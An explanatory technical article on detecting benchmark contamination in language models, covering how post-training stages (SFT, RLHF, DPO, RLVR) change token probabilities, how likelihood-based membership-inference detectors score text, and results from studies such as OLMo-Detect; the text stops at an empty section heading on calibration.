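# How instruction tuning and RLHF affect the detection of benchmark contamination

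## Contamination, post-training and the claim that one hides the other

Benchmark contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a language model's training data. Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, to compare models, and the comparison means little if a model has already trained on the questions. Many contamination tests use the probabilities a model assigns to text, since these are usually higher for text it trained on. But most models in use have also gone through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A common worry is that this later training makes the model's confidence more uniform and so hides the evidence of contamination.

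Questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, can leak into training data. One question asks how much a woman earns each day if her ducks lay 16 eggs and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The answer is $18. Anyone can download such questions, and people copy them into blog posts, quizzes and new datasets. Web crawlers then collect those pages, and developers train models on the crawled text.

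Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built an index of 46 terabytes of text and searched it for 1,000 GSM8K test questions. They counted a question as leaked if at least 80% of its overlapping 50-character strings turned up. They found 0.2% of the questions in DCLM-baseline, a corpus that ends in 2022, and 5.5% in the January 2025 Common Crawl (an appendix table gives 76 questions, or 7.6%, for that crawl). Most of these matches trace back to a single Hugging Face dataset, whose makers copied GSM8K questions and deliberately attached wrong answers to test whether models can spot errors. A model trained on that crawl would therefore have the questions in its data mostly without the right answers. This is unusual, since across the 24 benchmarks they checked, 58% of the leaked items in the same crawl came with the correct answer in the benchmark's own format.

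A leaked answer inflates the score because the model can recall it instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve 600 of 1,000 questions and has also memorised the answers to 100 questions picked at random. It would otherwise have failed about 40 of those 100, so it scores about 64% when its real ability is 60%. The extra points don't carry over to new problems. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) reports that small models pretrained on copies of a maths test set lost their whole advantage when the problems had new wording or new numbers.

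### The stages of training and what each one rewards

A detector that uses a model's probabilities can only pick up what some stage of training put into them, so it matters what each stage rewards. The stages also differ in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes an openly documented model family from the Allen Institute for AI. It reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word pieces) of pretraining, then 100 billion of mid-training, then another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the texts the models can handle. Post-training follows in several stages.

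In pretraining the model predicts each token of a huge corpus from the tokens before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the training loss is

−Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

and training pushes this sum down, which is the same as pushing up the probability of the text exactly as it stands. If the ducks question is in the corpus, pretraining makes the ducks question more likely.

Mid-training, which some developers call annealing, uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out that the term has no standard definition. According to *ReMiT* (2026), developers usually switch from general web text to a higher-quality mix with more code, science and reasoning, while lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to nearly zero. The curated maths problems they tend to add at this stage look a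 lot like benchmark items.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), most often as instruction tuning. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. SFT uses the same loss as pretraining, but Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers mask the prompt, so that only the answer tokens count. SFT on the ducks question therefore raises the likelihood of the worked solution given the question. It doesn't directly raise the likelihood of the question, so an auditor who scores only the question may miss the contamination.

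Preference training works from judgements about which of two answers is better. In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then writes answers of its own and shifts towards those with high predicted reward. In Lambert's notation the aim is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and π_ref is the model it started from. The second term penalises drift from the starting model, and β sets how heavily. Neither term asks the model to reproduce any particular text.

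Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. It takes a chosen and a rejected answer to the same prompt and widens the difference between their log-probabilities, relative to the starting model. DPO is a mixed case because the answers are fixed texts, often from other models, but the loss depends only on the margin between them. For example, if the chosen answer's log-probability goes from −40 to −42 and the rejected answer's goes from −41 to −50, the margin grows by 7 and the loss falls, although both answers become less likely. Lambert describes this double decline as a known weakness of DPO. A benchmark solution can therefore be the chosen answer in the preference data without becoming more probable.

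Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker. The model writes an answer to the ducks question, a program extracts the final number, and the reward is 1 if that number is 18 and 0 otherwise. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. According to Lambert, an RLVR run can return to the same questions hundreds or thousands of times, while SFT makes one or two passes. The update does not use the benchmark's written solution.

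Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) base their argument in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* on a difference between training objectives. Pretraining and SFT maximise the likelihood of given text, while reinforcement learning maximises the reward on text that the model itself produces. Most detectors use likelihood, which only pretraining and SFT optimise directly.

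People often use "RLHF" loosely to mean all of post-training, so a claim about how "RLHF" affects evidence of contamination could refer to several different training recipes. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe consisted of SFT, a reward model and RLHF. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, added RLVR after preference training. DeepSeek R1 went through two alternating rounds of SFT and reinforcement learning.

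### What an auditor measures

Membership inference is the task of deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. A member is a text that was in the data, and a non-member is a comparable text that was not. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) have the auditor compute a score s(x; M) for text x under model M and declare x a member if the score reaches a threshold λ. Non-members need to be comparable to members because some texts are easier to predict than others whether or not the model trained on them, as a nursery rhyme is easier than a chemistry abstract. For GSM8K, good non-members would be unpublished problems of the same style and difficulty.

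The simplest score is the log-likelihood, the average log-probability per token. For a text of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, the natural logarithms are −0.69, −0.69, −2.08 and −2.08, and their average is −1.39. The loss is the negative of this, 1.39 nats per token, where a nat is the unit for natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, in this case 4, the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If training on the text raises the last two probabilities to 0.25, the log-likelihood rises to −1.04 and the perplexity falls to 2.8.

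Suppose a detector gives three members scores of −1.6, −2.0 and −2.3, and three non-members scores of −1.9, −2.4 and −2.6. The membership gap, the difference between the two averages, is about 0.33 nats per token. AUROC (or AUC) is the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member. The member scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

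AUROC can make a detector look better than it is, because it averages over all thresholds and an accusation needs a strict one. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, therefore also ask for the true-positive rate (TPR) at a low false-positive rate (FPR). TPR at 1% FPR is the share of members a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of non-members. If a detector catches 4% at that setting, and 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked, it flags two leaked questions and nine or ten clean ones, so most of its accusations are false.

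Banaei and colleagues also distinguish between testing whether a single document leaked and testing whether a collection did. An auditor may only need to know whether GSM8K leaked, not whether the ducks question did. Differences too small to settle the matter for one item can add up over hundreds, given a suitable set of non-members for comparison.

What an auditor can measure depends on their access to the model. With open weights, they can compute the probability of every token in any text. Shi and colleagues assume somewhat less, "grey-box" access, meaning token probabilities through an interface but no weights. Some interfaces return probabilities only for tokens that the model generates, so the auditor can score the model's own answer to the ducks question, but not a given text such as the question or its reference solution. With text output alone, the auditor cannot obtain likelihoods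 and has to rely on behaviour, for instance how much repeated answers resemble each other.

### The masking claim in four steps

People rarely use a model straight after pretraining, as *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) observes, and some developers release only the finished assistant. So the auditor often has to test a post-trained model, with no earlier version to compare it with. The claim that post-training hides contamination matters most in that situation. Set out as an argument, it runs:

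1. Training on a text raises its likelihood, so members score above comparable non-members on average, and likelihood-based detectors read this gap.
2. Post-training changes the model's confidence, that is, how it spreads probability over possible next tokens.
3. That change shrinks the gap.
4. A contaminated model can therefore pass as clean.

The pretraining loss implies the direction of the gap in step 1, but not its size. If a detector was already performing close to chance before post-training, post-training did not hide much from it.

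The dispute is over steps 2 and 3. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that aligned models became more confident, including when they were wrong. The popular version of step 2, in which post-training "smooths" the model's confidence, suggests the opposite, that predictions become flatter and less certain.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2 in either version. Post-training can change every score without shrinking the gap between members and non-members, if it shifts both groups by the same amount. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning after contaminated SFT affects the two groups differently, bringing their log-probabilities closer together. Tao and colleagues make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning "erases the very signals" that traditional detectors rely on.

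Step 4 mostly follows from step 3, but it also requires the inflated score to survive post-training. If post-training removed the memorised answers along with the gap, a clean result on a contamination test would do little harm, because the benchmark score would be roughly accurate again. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* argues that the inflation does survive, and therefore treats the loss of evidence as a danger.

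### Where the contamination enters

The argument also depends on when the benchmark items entered the training data. In pretraining or mid-training, they enter as ordinary text, question included, and all of post-training comes afterwards. Some of that text can already look like SFT data. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, put instruction data into their annealing mix alongside web text, code and mathematics. A benchmark item in such a mix could appear as a question with its answer before post-training begins.

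In SFT, benchmark items enter as prompts paired with answers, so contamination should show up mainly in the likelihood the model assigns to those answers, and there is less later training to disturb this trace. Such leaks happen easily through public post-training datasets. Lambert reports that the Tülu 3 developers searched popular ones for eight-token overlaps with benchmarks and found MATH problems in the maths dataset NuminaMath and HumanEval problems in the coding dataset Evol-CodeAlpaca. They also found TruthfulQA questions in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, so benchmark items can leak in through preference training too.

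In reinforcement learning, a benchmark item supplies a question and a way to check the answer. The objective is not designed to raise the likelihood of the benchmark's text, so "erasing" is a misleading word. Any remaining trace is more likely to show in how the model answers, and a detector can fail on such an item even if no later training has masked anything.

A benchmark can enter training at more than one stage. Shi and colleagues document that OLMo 2's developers used GSM8K problems in both mid-training and RLVR; OLMo 2 is the predecessor of Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues warn that undisclosed training data can mislead studies of RLVR, because spurious rewards can appear to work as well as true ones if the mid-training mix already contained the evaluation.

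## How likelihood-based detectors score a text, and how well they work to begin with

The log-likelihood of a text depends on both how predictable the text is and whether the model trained on it, and a detector that uses only the loss cannot separate the two effects. Most other likelihood-based detectors start from the same token probabilities and differ in how they correct for predictability.

### What each detector computes

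The loss detector uses the log-likelihood itself as its score. For a text of N tokens, with pₜ for the probability of the t-th, this is

LL(x) = (1/N) Σₜ log pₜ.

Perplexity ranks texts in the same order as average log-likelihood per token, so it is effectively the same detector. This detector works only if training on a text raises its likelihood by a lot compared with how much texts normally vary in difficulty.

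The zlib detector divides by a rough measure of difficulty:

zlib score = LL(x) / C(x),

where C(x) is the size of the text in bytes after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. Both the loss and the compressed size are small for a page that repeats one sentence ten times, so the ratio doesn't flag it. The assumption is that compressed size tracks how predictable a text is. That holds for repeated strings, but zlib does not correct for a sentence that is predictable because of its meaning.

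Min-K% ignores the easy tokens. It averages the log-probabilities of the least likely K% of tokens, a set of positions S:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) Σₜ∈S log pₜ.

The idea is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens, such as a surname or an odd quantity, to which the model assigns very low probability, and that training on the text raises those probabilities the most.

Min-K%++ first standardises each token's log-probability. Kwak and Kim (2026), in *Gap-K%*, write the standardised value as

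zₜ = (log pₜ − μₜ) / σₜ,

where μₜ and σₜ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities over the whole vocabulary at that position, with each token weighted by its own probability. The score is the average of the lowest K% of these values. Suppose the actual next token has probability 0.2. If eight other tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, the actual token is the model's top choice and z is +2. If one other token has the whole 0.8, z is −2. The assumption is that training on a text makes its tokens stand out from the alternatives. The mean μₜ is also the negative of the entropy at that position, so later training that changes the entropy can change this score even where pₜ stays the same.

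Kwak and Kim's own detector, Gap-K%, replaces the mean with the log-probability of the model's top choice. They argue that the training gradient pushes each wrong token down in proportion to its probability, so confident wrong guesses get the hardest push and few should remain in a text the model trained on. In the example, the gap score is 0 in the first case and −2.5 in the second.

The neighbour detector compares the text with altered copies of itself:

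neighbour score = LL(x) − average of LL(x′) over the altered copies x′.

A second model makes the copies by replacing some of the words, for instance "bakes" with "cooks" in the ducks question. The copies should be about as difficult as the original, so if the original scores far higher, the model being tested has probably memorised its wording.

ReCaLL (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measures how a text's log-likelihood changes when the auditor puts known non-members in front of it. The score is the log-likelihood with this prefix divided by the log-likelihood without it. Xie and colleagues found that the prefix lowered the likelihood of members more than that of non-members.

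The reference detector subtracts the score that another model gives the same text:

reference score = LL(x; M) − LL(x; M_ref).

This equals the logarithm of the reference model's perplexity divided by the target's. It assumes that the reference model's perplexity on the text is about what the target's would have been without training on it. Such a model is hard to find, so auditors often settle for a smaller model from the same family. The smaller model usually trained on the same text but memorised less of it, so the subtraction also removes part of the evidence of contamination.

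LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack, goes further and builds the comparison from scratch. The auditor trains many reference models, some with the text in their data and some without. They fit one normal distribution to the scores from each group, then compute

Λ(x) = φ(s; μ_in, σ_in) / φ(s; μ_out, σ_out),

where s is the target model's score for the text and φ is the normal density. A ratio above 1 means that the score looks more like those of models that trained on the text. This corrects for the difficulty of each text separately, but few auditors can afford to train dozens of language models.

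### Ten tokens scored by hand

The invented probabilities below show how two detectors can disagree. The member is a text that is moderately hard to predict, and training made its unlikely tokens more probable. The non-member is very easy to predict except for two unlikely tokens.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
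| Non-member | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The member's ten log-probabilities add up to −8.44, so its average log-likelihood is −0.84 and its perplexity is 2.33. The non-member's add up to −8.10, so its average log-likelihood is −0.81 and its perplexity is 2.25. The loss detector therefore ranks the non-member slightly higher and gets the pair wrong.

With K = 20, Min-K% averages the log probabilities of the two least likely of the ten tokens. For the member, these tokens have probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, with logarithms −1.20 and −1.61, so the score is −1.41. For the non-member, they have probabilities 0.05 and 0.02, with logarithms −3.00 and −3.91, so the score is −3.45. The member scores much higher, so Min-K% ranks the pair correctly.

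A reference model could also correct the mistake. Suppose it gives the member a log-likelihood of −1.20 and the non-member −0.82. The differences are then 0.36 and 0.01, so the member scores higher.

Min-K% does better here because the example fits its assumption. It would miss a member containing a rare surname that the model never memorised, and it would wrongly flag an unseen text written in plain language. Early evidence on how often these errors occur was misleading.

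### Why early results looked better than they were

Researchers tested many of these detectors on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia pages about events. Its members date from before 2017 and its non-members from 2023 or later, so any model trained in between could have seen only the members. Xie and colleagues ran the detectors on WikiMIA and on MIMIR, which takes both members and non-members from the Pile, a public training corpus. For Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, ReCaLL's AUROC was 0.92 on WikiMIA's shortest texts and 0.56 on average across MIMIR. Min-K%++ scored 0.70 and 0.57 on the same tests, and the plain loss scored 0.64 and 0.54. Most of the detectors did fairly well on only one part of MIMIR, computer code, where they scored 0.72 to 0.74.

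The model was the same in both tests, so the difference had to come from the texts. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) built "blind" classifiers that judge a text without querying the language model. One checked whether the latest date mentioned in a WikiMIA text fell before 2023. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 52.3% of members, while the best published detector, Min-K%++, caught 43.2%. A classifier that looked only at which words occurred caught 94.7%.

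Das and colleagues beat the best published result on all eight collections they examined, though sometimes only narrowly. For one collection of arXiv papers, they flagged every paper that cited only work from before 2022. This caught 10.6% of members with no false positives, about twice what the best detector had caught at a 1% false-positive rate. The collection's makers had later narrowed the date gap between members and non-members to one month, taking members from February 2023 and non-members from March. The March papers were still about 25 times as likely to contain either "GPT-4" or a tag used for submissions to a computer-vision conference. With the narrower gap, word choice alone still slightly outperformed the best detector, but both caught under 3% of members.

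A detector can pick up such differences through the model's probabilities. A model trained in 2022 will assign low probability to text about a 2023 news event, whether or not it trained on any particular older page. High scores on these collections therefore don't show whether a detector can recognise members.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) built MIMIR to try to remove this problem. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, they ran five detectors on the Pythia models and found that most did little better than guessing on most kinds of text. They attribute the weak signal to the enormous size of the training data and to the model seeing most of it about once. They also found that a detector can appear to succeed because members and non-members have different dates.

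MIMIR may instead understate how well detectors work, because its non-members share text with the model's training data. Duan and colleagues removed a candidate only if more than 80% of its 13-word sequences also appeared in that data, and the remaining non-members still overlap heavily with it. Even a perfect detector would score poorly if it flagged these texts for the parts the model had seen.

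### OLMo-Detect

*OLMo-Detect*, released in October 2026, addresses both problems. OLMo 2's developers published the data from every training stage, so Shi and colleagues could search all of it. They kept a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in that data, and the average overlap was 5.3%. They then chose members to match the non-members in length and vocabulary, and in date and quality where they had that information. A word-based classifier with no access to the model scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on every kind of text, so it could not tell the two groups apart.

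The test covers nine sources of text from pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. Shi and colleagues ran 15 detectors that need no labelled examples and three that learn from known members or non-members. Of the 15, zlib, one of the oldest and simplest, scored highest, with an average AUROC of 0.68. Min-K% reached 0.66 and perplexity 0.65. Min-K%++, which had looked much better on WikiMIA, scored only 0.56.

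Training detectors on labeled examples hardly helped. The best of the three supervised detectors, which classifies texts by how the loss changes from token to token, also reached 0.68 when its training examples came from the same source as the test texts, but fell to 0.61 when they came from the other eight sources.

An AUROC of 0.68 is too low to support a claim that a model was trained on a particular text. At a 5% false-positive rate, the zlib method identified 28% of training texts overall and only 13% of those from pretraining.

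Performance differed greatly between kinds of text, which the overall averages don't show. The eight detectors that worked at all, which Shi and colleagues define as an overall AUROC of at least 0.60, averaged 0.86 on three sets of purpose-built maths problems and 0.59 on everything else. Detectors scored highest on mid-training data, mostly because it included GSM8K. Without the maths sets, the spread between the three stages fell from 0.17 to 0.06.

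Stack Exchange posts make a good comparison with GSM8K because both entered OLMo 2's training data at the same stage, with each text appearing six times. The same eight detectors averaged 0.88 on GSM8K and 0.61 on the posts. Neither the stage nor the number of repetitions can explain this difference. Mathematical content alone doesn't explain it either, since the detectors scored 0.57 on ordinary web pages about maths.

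For benchmark contamination, GSM8K is the most relevant case. The members are questions from its official training split and the non-members are from its test split, so both have the same writers and style. Zlib's AUROC was 0.76 for the smallest model, 0.89 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.99 for the two largest. On Olmo 3, the five best detectors scored between 0.95 and 1.00. An auditor of these models could have told nearly all the leaked questions from the clean ones.

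Even here, the choice of detector matters a great deal. ReCaLL scored 0.10 on GSM8K, meaning it ranked the member below the non-member in nine out of ten pairs. Shi and colleagues explain that GSM8K problems have such a rigid format that the non-members in the prefix act as worked examples, which help the model predict the member instead of disrupting its predictions. ReCaLL's scores therefore separate members from non-members well, but an auditor who read them in the usual direction would draw the opposite conclusion.

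### The post-training data, and which model Shi and colleagues scored

Shi and colleagues scored only the final models, after SFT, DPO and RLVR, so even the results for pretraining text describe instruction-tuned models. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four model sizes.

| Detector | Web pages (pretraining) | GSM8K (mid-training) | SFT data | DPO data | RLVR data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
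| Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| Zlib | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Min-K% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Neighbour | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

The SFT texts are chatbot conversations and multilingual instructions, and the non-members come from unused parts of the same collections. The SFT texts are only a little easier to detect than web pages, even though SFT directly raises the likelihood of its answers and came much later in training. The SFT column is also the only one where Min-K%++ scores highest of the detectors.

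On DPO data, four of the five detectors do worse than guessing, and the model may assign members a lower probability than non-members. DPO could cause this because it can lower the probability of both answers in a pair, but the evidence is weak. With about 100 texts in each group, chance alone moves an AUROC by about 0.04. Shi and colleagues also had to generate the non-members' answers by rerunning the developers' procedure, and small differences in those answers could affect the scores.

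In the RLVR column, perplexity scored 0.96 on the GSM8K problems and 0.82 on the MATH problems. These scores don't prove that reinforcement learning leaves a strong trace in likelihood, because OLMo 2 had already trained on the same GSM8K questions in mid-training. The MATH result is harder to attribute, but the SFT data contained several other maths collections, so reinforcement learning may not have been the only exposure there either. Detectors that compare a model's repeated answers stayed at about chance on this data.

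Without an earlier checkpoint for comparison, these results provide limited evidence about masking. The GSM8K result shows that contamination from mid-training can remain detectable after a full post-training pipeline. It doesn't show that post-training left the evidence unchanged, since RLVR on the same questions may have strengthened it. Similarly, post-training may have weakened the signal on web pages, where the score was 0.64, or the signal may already have been weak.

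For ordinary pretraining text, other evidence favours the second explanation, that the detectors were weak to begin with. Most detectors were close to chance even on the Pythia models, which had no post-training. In a controlled comparison of twin OLMo 2 models, detectors without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance. A detector's failure on a post-trained model is therefore poor evidence that post-training hid signs of contamination by such text.

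### Stronger attacks and larger samples

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and Shumailov (2025) tested whether a stronger detector would find much more than weaker ones do by running LiRA at an unusually large scale. They trained models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, along with the many reference models that LiRA requires, on over 20 billion tokens of web text altogether. LiRA succeeded on pretrained models, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. This suggests that a single pretraining text often leaves little for any detector to find, at least in models of that size.

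Detectors work better when they test many texts together. In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of individual paragraphs into one test for a document or a collection. They argue that membership inference on language models succeeds only when it tests several documents at once.

A detector that is weak on single questions can still work on a whole benchmark, as a rough calculation shows. If scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.57 means that the average scores of leaked and unleaked questions differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That gap is nearly useless for judging one question. But with 1,000 leaked questions and 1,000 comparable unleaked ones, its standard error is only 0.045 standard deviations, so the gap is more than five standard errors. If post-training halved the gap, the AUROC would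 only fall from 0.57 to about 0.54, but the gap would drop to under three standard errors, which is much weaker evidence of contamination.

The calculation depends on the non-members being comparable to the members. A difference in style that shifted scores by a quarter of a standard deviation would look exactly like contamination, and a larger sample would only make the false result more convincing. Shi and colleagues measured how large such errors can get by replacing their matched members with randomly chosen ones. On web pages about maths, the AUROC of perplexity rose by 0.29 while that of zlib fell by 0.31. Few auditors have a matched set as good as GSM8K's two splits, and without one they could mistake a clean model for a contaminated one or the reverse.

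## Whether preference training makes outputs less or more certain

The second step of the masking claim is that post-training changes a model's confidence. "Confidence" can mean three things here, and a single training run can raise one while lowering another.

### Three meanings of confidence

Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ p log p.

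The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0 when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Researchers usually average it over text that the model generates, and they can compute it without knowing whether that text is correct.

Calibration compares the model's probabilities with how often it is right. If a model gives a probability of 70% to each of 100 answers and 70 of them are correct, it is well calibrated on those answers. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group the answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by group size. A model with 90% confidence in every answer and 70% accuracy has an ECE of 20%, and so does one with 50% confidence in every answer and 70% accuracy. A high ECE alone doesn't show whether the model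 is overconfident or underconfident.

The third meaning is the probability that the model assigns to a given text, which an auditor scores with a likelihood-based detector. At each position, this depends only on the probability of the token that comes next in the text.

Suppose a base model begins its answer to the ducks question with "Let's" 40% of the time, "She" 30% and "16" 30%. After preference training the figures are 95%, 3% and 2%. The entropy at this position has fallen from 1.09 to 0.23 nats, so the model is much more certain of how to begin. But if the reference solution begins with "She", the log-probability of that word has fallen from −1.20 to −3.51. An auditor scoring the reference solution might wrongly conclude that training had made the model less certain. Calibration could have improved or worsened, since all three openings can lead to $18.

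### How a reward changes the old probabilities

The RLHF objective, expected reward minus a KL penalty weighted by β, has an exact solution. Written as sums over the possible answers y to one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π_ref(y)].

Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β))].

The denominator would be a probability distribution if its values added up to 1. Dividing by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), gives

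π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence has its minimum, 0, only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π*. The new probability of an answer is therefore its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The table applies this to a model that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three possible answers. Answers without a stated reward get a reward of 0.

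| | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.03 |
| Reward 1 on the first, β = 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Reward 1 on the third, β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| Reward 1 on the third, β = 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Reward −1 on the first, β = 1 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1.07 |

For the second row, multiplying 0.5 by exp(1/0.5), or 7.39, gives 3.69. The other two answers stay at 0.3 and 0.2, and dividing all three values by their total of 4.19 gives the new probabilities.

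Preference training is likely, but not guaranteed, to make outputs more certain. Rewarding the answer that was already most likely sharpens the distribution a lot. If the least likely answer is rewarded instead, a small update evens out the probabilities and raises entropy slightly, but a larger one makes that answer much more likely than the others and lowers entropy below its starting value. Penalising the most likely answer also raises entropy.

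Text that was fairly likely under the old model can lose probability whether or not entropy falls. In the second row, the second answer drops from 0.30 to 0.07 because the first answer gained probability. In the third row, entropy rises, and the answer that was most likely under the old model still drops from 0.50 to 0.37.

A related rule covers each step of reinforcement learning. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that entropy falls if the covariance between an answer's log-probability and its advantage (how much better the answer did than expected) is positive, and rises if it is negative. In the example, the covariance is 0.17 when the reward goes to the first answer and −0.12 when it goes to the third. Cui and colleagues found that it stayed mostly positive throughout training. A model can only earn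 rewards for answers it produces, and early in training many of those rewards go to answers it already favoured.

RLHF also pushes models towards sharper outputs. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that RLHF greatly over-represents the majority when people disagree about which answer is better. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. Reward models usually assume that the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward, so A's reward is higher by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the starting model gave both answers the same probability, the trained model's odds for A are 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the model gives A 60%, matching the population. With β = 0.1, it gives A 98%. The paper therefore predicts high confidence on almost every output, whether or not the model is accurate.

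### What happens to a model's own outputs

The measurements mostly agree with this prediction. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries of each post varied. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike than the SFT model's, both in wording and in meaning as measured by sentence embeddings (vectors that represent each text). A third measure, based on how often sentences contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

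The loss of variety was much smaller when Kirk and colleagues compared summaries of different posts, so RLHF mainly narrowed the range of answers to each prompt. They found no meaningful difference in diversity between their instruction-following models, but they suspected that their measures did not suit long answers. They also tried a larger β, which should keep the model closer to the SFT version and so preserve more variety, but it reduced variety instead. The exact solution above describes the best possible policy for a given reward, which a real training run may not reach.

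*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) later measured the probabilities directly, comparing the branching factor of base and aligned Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The branching factor is e raised to the average entropy per token, which gives the effective number of plausible next tokens. In the three-answer example, rewarding the first answer lowers the branching factor from 2.8 to 1.6. According to *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which builds on the same work, alignment sharply concentrates probability early in the answer, and step-by-step reasoning extends the effect to later positions. The aligned models received their prompts in the official chat format, so the comparison with base models reflects the format as well as the training.

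Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems produces the largest drops in entropy. Cui and colleagues trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms and no KL penalty. Entropy fell by 73% in the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain in that time. Entropy then kept falling towards zero.

Rewarding correct answers does not require such a large fall in entropy. If every correct answer earns the same reward, the exact solution with a very small β drops the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. A correct solution to the ducks question can usually be worded in many ways, so much of the entropy could remain. Without a KL penalty, however, the objective does not reward keeping that variety, and these models mostly lost it.

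Cui and colleagues fitted performance R to entropy H with the formula R = −a·exp(H) + b, where a and b are constants for a given model and dataset. The formula implies that performance rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of b − a at zero entropy. But this relationship can change with the training method. When they limited updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, a 32-billion-parameter model kept more than ten times the entropy that remained when ordinary GRPO plateaued. It also averaged 52.2 on seven maths benchmarks, compared with 45.8 under ordinary GRPO.

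Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a different method in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems and added a term to the objective that kept entropy near its starting value. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems kept rising and ended higher than in the ordinary run, where entropy collapsed. They also found that less varied training data made the collapse worse.

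Sharpening also varies between prompts. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) tracks the entropy of the answer's first token, which allows a clean comparison between training methods because that token depends only on the prompt. The entropy fell steadily during reinforcement learning. After one pass through the data, it was substantially lower on high-reward examples than on low-reward ones. An average over all prompts can therefore hide a large change on prompts the model handles well.

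*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reports that entropy also falls in contaminated models after GRPO. But low entropy alone is not a sign of contamination, because Tao and colleagues saw entropy collapse on clean questions too.

### What happens to calibration

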